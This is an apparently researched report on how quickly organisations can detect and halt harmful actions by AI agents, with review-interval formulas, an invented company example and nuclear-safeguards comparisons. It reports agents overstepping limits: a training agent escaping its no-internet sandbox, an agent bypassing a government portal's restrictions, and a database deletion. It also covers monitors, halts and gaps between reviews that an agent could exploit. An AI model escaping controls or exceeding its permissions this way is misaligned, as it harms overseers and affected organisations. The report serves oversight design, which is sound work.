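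Experienced users do seem to keep watching. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of these stretches, compared with 5% for newer users. But the most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption rates are therefore a poor measure of how quickly people spot a dangerous action. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and if it asks before the risky step, there is no detection delay.

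Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action because it believes they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. In its view, people need to be able to monitor the agent and intervene. This is reasonable for most of the actions in its sample. But when an action's H is a few seconds, even an attentive person will intervene too late unless they see the action before the agent takes it.

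All of these figures come from people who were using an agent at the time. When agents work overnight or in large numbers, L depends on when somebody reads the action log. If a reviewer reads it every morning, an action taken at a random time goes unread for 12 hours on average. With a weekly review, the average is three and a half days.

Those averages assume that the reviewer reads everything. A person who spent ten seconds on each action could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so a firm with 100,000 actions a day would need about 35 full-time reviewers. If the firm reviewed a random 5% instead, it would miss 95% of harmful actions that occurred only once. For those, L would last until someone noticed the damage.

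### How soon automated monitors notice

Large developers therefore use AI to monitor other AI systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company set up after the Hugging Face incident. Simple detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

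Together these two limits allow up to an hour. They don't limit how long the monitor takes to pick up an act, and they don't apply to an act it never picks up. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Wider coverage is expensive, since OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November 2026 the company was monitoring its most advanced models in almost all uses, and in every internal use that involved tools, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

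An incident on September 20, 2026 tested the system. An agent in training, which should have had no internet access, found a way to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot gives the times:

- The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
- A person acknowledged it three minutes later.
- The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

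OpenAI detected the problem in half its target time, but its staff took five times the allowed 30 minutes to respond. In total, the agent could have continued for about 2 hours and 48 minutes. The harm seems to have been slight. But the first question had left OpenAI's network before anyone could react, and if it had contained a password, an alert after 15 minutes could not have undone the leak. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

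People outside the company can wait much longer to find out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics. The Australian officials responsible for the portal heard about it only in September, so for them L was about three months. TechSpot does not report how much of that time passed before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

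### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since made the response time (R) much shorter for its research systems. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system connects all the company's research work that runs a model and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

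The halt works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a particular program. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay occurs because the infrastructure stores each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If the Control Room breaks down, the models' output also stops.

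The 35 seconds start once a person or system has decided to stop the job, so they exclude the time before an alert and the time people spend deciding how to respond to it. The halt shortens R but does not change L.

How much a faster halt helps depends on how long detection takes. With a 35-second halt on September 20, OpenAI could have stopped the run in under 19 minutes if the person who acknowledged the alert had acted at once, or in about 46 minutes if staff had used the full half hour after the alert. Both are much shorter than the actual 2 hours and 48 minutes. If a company finds problems only by reading its logs every morning, and also takes two and a half hours to stop an agent, its average total is 14.5 hours. A 35-second halt would only reduce this to 12 hours.

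Large teams of agents make the difference clearer. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. If 10,000 agents each took one action a minute, they would take 150,000 actions in the 15 minutes before an alert and fewer than 6,000 in the 35 seconds after a halt order. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, that would mean about 1,200 irreversible actions before the alert and fewer than 50 after the order.

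The same holds for Knight Capital's losses. At $10 million a minute, the firm would have lost about $6 million with a halt after 35 seconds, and $150 million if it had waited 15 minutes for an alert.

Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done. Emails it sent stay sent, and a program it started on another computer may keep running until somebody stops it separately. If the agent deleted a database, R has to include the time to restore the backup.

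OpenAI built the Control Room for the research stage, when it also isolates models from the internet. Once its employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. At that stage, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour, filters and monitoring. Once the model is public, OpenAI also investigates misuse after the fact, partly because it can then combine evidence from several accounts.

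### When the law starts the clock

Several new laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, although the EU is still phasing in its rules for them. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

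| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | The developer discovers the incident |
| EU, AI Act (high-risk systems) | 15 days, 10 days after a death, or 2 days for widespread incidents and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
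| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | The calendar |

None of the three reporting deadlines starts when the agent acts. Suppose an agent causes a reportable incident on March 1 and its developer finds it in a monthly log review on March 31. A report to New York by April 3 or to California by April 15 would be on time, up to 45 days after the act. A developer that reviewed its logs once a year could report an incident more than a year after it happened and still meet the deadline.

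The IAEA's timeliness goals are measured from the diversion, whereas the AI reporting laws limit only what happens after L has ended. These laws may even give a developer a reason not to look very hard, because it has no duty to report an incident it has not discovered.

Legislators had a good reason for this choice, since a company cannot report an incident it doesn't know about. An early report can shorten R by letting an agency warn other companies whose agents might do the same thing. But the deadlines don't ensure that anyone will detect an incident soon. The Illinois audits take place whether or not anyone has discovered an incident, but if an agent acted just after one audit, the next could be a year away, and auditors might still miss the act.

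The laws also leave out most companies that use agents. The American laws apply to developers of the largest models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, depends on thresholds for the amount of computing used in training. A shop or hospital that only uses these models is below any such threshold. The reporting duties also concern severe events, which would not normally include a deletion like Lemkin's.

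Developers can disclose more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, included six reports of concerning behaviour by the company's models over the previous six months. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. These reports help other developers learn what to watch for, but a report published months later is too late to stop the act it describes.

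### H compared with L + R

The table applies the rule L + R < H to each kind of action. "Prompt halt" means that an alert comes after 15 minutes, a person decides three minutes later, and the halt follows within 35 seconds. The three-minute decision is an assumption, because on September 20 a person had only acknowledged the alert three minutes after it came.

| Action | H | L + R | Soon enough? |
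|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data that has no backup | Seconds | About 19 minutes with a prompt halt | No |
| Deleting data that has a backup, as at Replit | As long as the backup exists | Probably a few days at Replit | Yes |
| Publishing a password or sending out confidential data | Seconds to minutes | About 19 minutes with a prompt halt, and 2 hours 48 minutes on September 20, 2026 | No |
| Runaway trading, as at Knight Capital | Seconds for each trade | About 45 minutes | No, but a faster response would have reduced the loss |
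| Ordering goods that ship eight hours later | 8 hours | Under an hour with good monitoring, or more than 12 hours on average with a daily log review | Yes with monitoring, and at most one time in three with the daily review |
| Unsanctioned activity that spreads to other companies | Days to weeks | At least 57 days at OpenAI in 2026, if nobody noticed before the outage | No |
| Small decisions that add up, or the loss of staff who could take over | Months, as a rough estimate | Up to a year for a yearly audit, plus the time to rehire or retrain | Often not |

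## Setting review intervals for an AI-run organization

In an AI-run organization, AI agents do most of the work and people supervise them, partly by reading logs of the agents' actions. How often people read the logs largely determines the detection lag (L). If the organization can estimate the time to irreversible harm (H) for each kind of action and measure its own response time (R), it can use the rule L + R < H to set a safe review interval.

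### From the rule to an interval

1. List every kind of action the agents have permission to take, including those they rarely take. Waghmare and Sufi, who built software that sorts agents' actions by how far anyone can undo them, put any action missing from their list in the least reversible class. That is a sensible default for an organization too.
2. Estimate the shortest plausible H for each kind. Deleting a file that has a backup and deleting one that has none are different kinds of action, even though the agent uses the same command.
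3. Measure R in a drill that starts with an alert and ends when staff have undone the action. The drill should cover effects outside the organization. *Always-On Agents* distinguishes correcting an agent's memory, unwinding a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.
4. Subtract R from H, then subtract the time reviewers need to read through a batch of entries (D). The reviews have to fall within the time that remains.
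5. Decide how likely timely detection has to be, and work out how many reviews that takes.
6. Divide the remaining time by the number of reviews.

Let p be the chance that one review reveals a harmful action, and q the chance of timely detection that the organization wants. If the reviews are independent, it needs

n = ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p)

reviews, rounded up. The interval T between them must then be shorter than

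(H − R − D)/n

This holds even if the agent acts just after a review. Two reviews give a 99% chance of detection if p is 90%, but it takes four to reach 99% if p is 70%.

Later reviews must cover the same actions again, because a reviewer who reads only the newest log entries will not catch a problem missed in yesterday's entries. In nuclear safeguards, by comparison, an inspector who overlooks a missing container in March can still find it missing in April.

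An organization can estimate p, the chance that a single review catches a violation, by planting harmless fake violations in the log. If reviewers find 45 out of 50, the best estimate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Two reviews give a 99% chance of detection if p is 90%, but 95% if p is 78%.

### When no time is left

For some actions, H − R − D is zero or negative, so no review interval is short enough. A fuller log may make such an action easier to recognize as harmful, but reviewers would still read about it too late. Saving a copy of whatever the agent is about to change can help, because it lengthens H. Waghmare and Sufi count such a copy only if the system confirms that it exists before the agent acts.

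The organization then has three options: a person approves the action beforehand, the system delays it, or the agent loses permission to take it.

Prior approval suits actions that are rare and serious. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should require beforehand. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a computer security agent that takes a similar approach. It can isolate an email or cut off a user's session on its own, but needs human authorization to wipe data or destroy a credential. It must also write a script for reversing each action it proposes.

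With an imposed delay, the action waits for a fixed time and then goes ahead unless somebody objects. This adds the length of the delay to H, so the delay must be longer than

nT + D + R − H

Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that operators at some plants must declare certain deliveries and hold the material for a set time so that inspectors can come at short notice and check it.

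Delaying an action helps only if reviewers look at it before the delay ends. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows a deferred action to end in a rollback when its time runs out. Cancelling by default is safer than proceeding by default, because if actions proceed by default, a reviewer's absence has the same effect as an approval.

If the action can't wait and nobody can check it in time, the organization has to take the permission away or accept the risk.

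### An invented company

This example uses an invented company and invented figures. The company sells kitchen equipment to restaurants and has 200 agents. Of these, 120 handle purchasing, refunds and customers' questions, and 80 write and release software. Together they take about 100,000 actions a day, nearly all of which only read data or edit drafts.

Reviewers start at 9 a.m. every day, including weekends, and take six hours to read the log. The next day, a different person rereads every entry in the four largest risky categories. Each reading has a 90% chance of catching a harmful action, so the company has a 99% chance of catching it if both readings happen in time.

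| Action | Number a day | Shortest H | R | Longest safe interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting records that have a 30-day backup | 100 | 30 days | 1 day | 14 days | Passes under daily review |
| Refunding a customer | 600 | 3 days | 2 hours | 32 hours | Passes under daily review |
| Paying a supplier | 150 | 1 hour | 1 hour | None | Passes with a three-day delay |
| Releasing code | 30 | Minutes | 30 minutes | None | Passes with a three-day delay |
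| Sending a file in a live customer chat | 200 | Seconds | No remedy | None | Never passes |
| Deleting a backup | Almost none | Seconds | No remedy | None | Never passes |

Refunds pass because the company's payment processor waits three days before sending the money and can cancel until then. Subtracting two hours for the response and six for reading from those 72 hours leaves 64, or 32 for each of the two reviews. This schedule would fail if the reviewers took weekends off. They might not read a refund issued just after 9 a.m. on Friday until Monday afternoon, up to 78 hours later, after the money had gone.

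After-the-fact review is not enough for supplier payments unless they are delayed, because the bank may complete a payment within an hour and the company needs an hour to reach the bank. The delay has to be longer than 2 × 24 + 6 + 1 − 1 = 54 hours, and the company chooses 72. Its suppliers allow 30 days for payment, so the wait has almost no downside.

The same delay is more burdensome for code. Most bad releases would do damage slowly, for example by showing a wrong price, but one might expose customer data within minutes, and the company cannot tell beforehand which releases would do damage quickly. With a three-day delay, about 90 releases are waiting at any time, and some depend on others in the queue. An urgent repair can skip the queue if an engineer approves it.

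Customers in a live chat won't wait three days for a file, and the company doesn't want to staff an approval desk all night. It therefore limits the chat agents to public documents, so that a wrongly sent file does no harm. It also takes away every agent's permission to delete backups, which two managers delete by hand instead.

#### Counting the reviewer hours

Reviewers need about one minute for a deletion or refund, three for a supplier payment and 20 for a code release.

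| Action | Hours for one reading of a day's entries | Hours for two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Refunds | 10 | 20 |
| Supplier payments | 7.5 | 15 |
| Code releases | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 29.2 | 58.3 |

Finishing 58.3 hours of reading in six hours takes ten reviewers. Having ten on duty every day takes 14 people who each work five days a week, or about one reviewer for every 14 agents.

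That is a lot of people for a company that bought agents to save labour. The company could read most small refunds only once and accept a 90% chance of detection for them. Doing this for 500 of the 600 refunds would save just over eight hours a day. But a person who knew the size limit for a single reading could then steer an agent into issuing many refunds just below it.

### One drastic act or slow drift

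The table covers single harmful acts, the counterpart of abrupt diversion. Agents can also do harm gradually, as in protracted diversion. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly distinguishes immediate harms, such as scams and leaks, from gradual ones, such as people losing their skills.

Suppose the company's refunds normally average $40, with a standard deviation of $30, and the agents slowly become more generous until the average is $40.50, which costs the company $300 a day. No single refund looks wrong, so a reviewer could read every one twice without noticing the change.

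It can find the drift by comparing averages. If it sets the threshold so that 5% of comparisons without drift raise a false alarm, comparing one day's 600 refunds detects the drift only 11% of the time. Comparing a month's 18,000 refunds detects it 72% of the time, because random differences largely cancel out over more refunds.

If the company can tolerate a total loss of $50,000, H for this drift is about 167 days. That allows five monthly comparisons, which together have a better than 99% chance of detecting the drift. This assumes that $40 stays the right average. If a supplier ships a bad batch of ovens, honest refunds will rise too, and somebody has to find the cause before blaming the agents.

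The company therefore needs two schedules, a daily one for single acts and a monthly one for totals. Shortening the daily interval would do little about the drift.

Neither schedule needs to be secret. The procedure already covers the case where the harmful act comes just after a review, so an agent gains no extra time by knowing the timetable. Random selection is still useful if reviewers read only a sample of entries, because an agent can't predict which ones they will check.

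### Treating a missed review as an alarm

The refund schedule has 16 hours of slack, because the second reading ends at most 54 hours after a refund, cancelling takes two more, and the money goes out at 72 hours. If a review is more than 16 hours late, some refunds will go out after only one reading. The company should stop issuing refunds before a review is that late, even if nobody suspects a problem, and treat a gap in the log the same way.

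The IAEA has a similar power to report a state when it cannot verify that nothing is missing. Baker notes that in practice it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations. A company can be stricter, because pausing refunds for an afternoon inconveniences a few customers, while accusing a government of non-compliance can start an international crisis.

The calculation depends on the reviews taking place, and without them the company doesn't know how long a harmful refund might go unnoticed. The pause doesn't imply that anyone did anything wrong, since a reviewer may be ill or a server may have failed.

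### The case for relying mainly on later review

Prior approval slows agents down. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of agents working on test tasks. Under one rule, the agents would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or for more than one in five of their actions. Anthropic also notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

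In the invented company, approving the 880 deletions, refunds, payments and releases beforehand would take 29 hours of reading a day, half the time needed to read them twice afterwards. The bigger drawback would be delay, because a refund that an agent proposed at 6 p.m. would wait until 9 a.m. unless somebody worked at night.

People who approve hundreds of routine requests are also likely to stop reading them carefully. A reviewer who sees a whole day's payments together can notice that five went to the same new bank account, which someone approving them one at a time could easily miss. These are good reasons to prefer later review wherever H allows it.

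These reasons are weaker where H is short. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what users want. If an agent misreads an instruction and sends out a confidential file, a review the next morning comes too late, however fast or thorough it is. Reviewers can also rubber-stamp a log, perhaps more easily than a request for approval, because the actions in it are already done and most turned out fine.

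An organization can avoid much of the approval burden by choosing carefully which actions need approval. One of Waghmare and Sufi's rules requires approval when an agent that has already read data tries an action that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. The recordings included 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. This rule would have held all 29 for approval, while a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have held 18. Across the 1,209 harmless runs, it needed nine more approvals than the simpler rule.

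The result comes from replaying old recordings of one AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all 11 extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. It also doesn't show that a person would have refused the 29 requests. But it suggests that slightly changing which actions need approval can matter more than greatly changing the number that do.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

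The IAEA can start from its own figures for significant quantities and conversion times, but nobody has equivalent figures for AI agents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says nuclear verification is strong because experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, and finds no comparable way to detect harmful AI outcomes before they appear. Chemical weapons inspectors can check whether a substance is present, but Uppsala University (2026) observes that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

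Even deciding whether somebody can undo an action involves judgement. Sufi, working with an AI assistant, rated 148 of the tools in his and Waghmare's registry and agreed with the assistant's draft rating for only 75. He rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than the assistant had. An organization that follows the procedure should expect similar disagreements over H, and can settle them cautiously by choosing the shorter estimate.

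Agents also work in parallel. A nuclear plant can lose only as much plutonium as it has, and somebody has to carry it out. Suppose a faulty instruction made all 120 of the company's purchasing agents issue a $40 refund every minute. In one day they would issue 172,800 refunds worth $6.9 million. The reviewers would need 2,880 hours to read them once, far more than the six hours assumed. The company needs a cap, in effect its own significant quantity, such as 900 refunds a day, above which the system stops and alerts someone.

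A deeper problem is that information can be stolen by copying it. Material accountancy works because stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, and police might still recover it. A copied customer file leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory shows nothing missing, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. The same is true of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. To detect this kind of theft, reviewers therefore have to monitor what information leaves the organization.

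If the reviewer is also an AI, the intervals could be much shorter. Suppose it reviewed the company's queue every five minutes, finished reading within a minute and could cancel a payment or release within another. Two reviews, including any cancellation, would then take at most 12 minutes, so a 15-minute delay could replace the three-day one.

But two AI reviews may not be independent. If the second reviewer missed half of what the first missed because both used the same model, the two reviews would catch 95% of harmful actions instead of 99%, letting five times as many through. An AI reviewer may also be inconsistent. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, tests its AI reviewer by running the same case repeatedly, and treats a mix of approvals and refusals as a sign that the instructions are unclear. Planted violations are a good way to test AI reviewers too, and the company could run thousands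 of them.

In other ways, agents are easier to supervise than nuclear plants. Software can record every action as it happens, while a plutonium plant has to stop production for a full stocktaking. A company can also pause an agent remotely, as OpenAI's 35-second halt shows. Above all, it owns its agents and needs nobody's permission to inspect them, whereas the IAEA depends on the state it is checking. A company can therefore measure and improve R instead of having to guess what governments would do.

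The company should repeat the measurements and the rest of the procedure whenever it changes a model or a permission. The IAEA's conversion times did not change between 2001 and 2022, but AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, according to Uppsala University. A new model that works ten times as fast can do ten times as much between two reviews.

### Earlier proposals to borrow nuclear timing

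Researchers have applied nuclear verification to AI since at least 2023, though mostly to agreements between countries about training large models. Those agreements raise the same timing problem as an AI-run organization, but the inspected party is a government or a large developer that may want to cheat.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that specialized AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that inspectors examine a random sample of the chips. He calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end.

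His main example is a run of 10^25 calculations somewhere among ten million chips worldwide. Spread over a year, the run would need only about 100 of them, so inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to be likely to find one of those 100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Refusing to cooperate would count as a sign of guilt.

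The 30 days in this calculation are not based on an estimate of H, and Shavit himself notes that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably, so discovering the run after it has ended may be too late. He proposes looking for smaller runs so that inspectors catch a large one while it is still under way, which raises the number of checks proportionally. Catching the run when it was a tenth complete would take about 2,300 inspectors.

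Baker's study drew broader lessons from nuclear arms control, including random checks and several independent layers of monitoring. He also sketched a hypothetical inspection system, without recommending it as policy, in which data centres might have to hold AI chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, much as nuclear plants hold deliveries for inspectors. But he repeated the common belief that the IAEA inspects often enough to find a diversion before a state can finish a weapon. The inspection intervals he cites are at least as long as the IAEA's longest conversion times, so copying them for AI would leave no time to respond.

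*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also presents the IAEA as a model of timely verification, citing the exposure of Iran's secret enrichment plant in the early 2000s as an example. But an exile group, not the IAEA, made the plant public.

Two other proposals address parts of the timing problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit randomly chosen chips only to check that nobody has tampered with the remote monitoring, which would keep L short without constant visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows the idea of breakout time for the period between starting to build a superintelligence and succeeding. Destroying chips would lengthen that period, but the draft favors letting countries keep using them under supervision,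 on the grounds that monitoring is feasible.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more doubtful about how much time there would be. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, he warned that some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, minutes or even seconds. He hoped AI auditors might be fast enough to help, but thought nobody yet knew for which risks. He also pointed out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and that the findings had not prevented the war.

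In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. States can volunteer monthly or quarterly reports to the IAEA instead of yearly ones, which lets the agency follow up sooner. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly volunteer more information. She rates compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware as much less feasible because no international body has the power to demand them.

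The closest counterpart to L + R < H is a model of an agreement between two rival powers to pause frontier AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a country that secretly resumed work would need to catch up with the paused leader, then subtracts the time the leader needs to restart. He calls the result the response window, and the violation has to be detected within it.

The window shrinks even if both sides obey the agreement, because their computing power keeps growing and a later cheat could move faster. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later, so an inspection schedule that was safe at first would become too slow. The agreement would stop being worth its monitoring costs to the two countries after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the leader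 needed two months to restart. These times depend on values Gan chose for illustration.

Gan's example also shows that monitoring can deter cheating without being likely to catch it in time. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Catching 90% of such attempts in time would take about six times as much monitoring, and neither country in the example would agree to pay for even twice as much.
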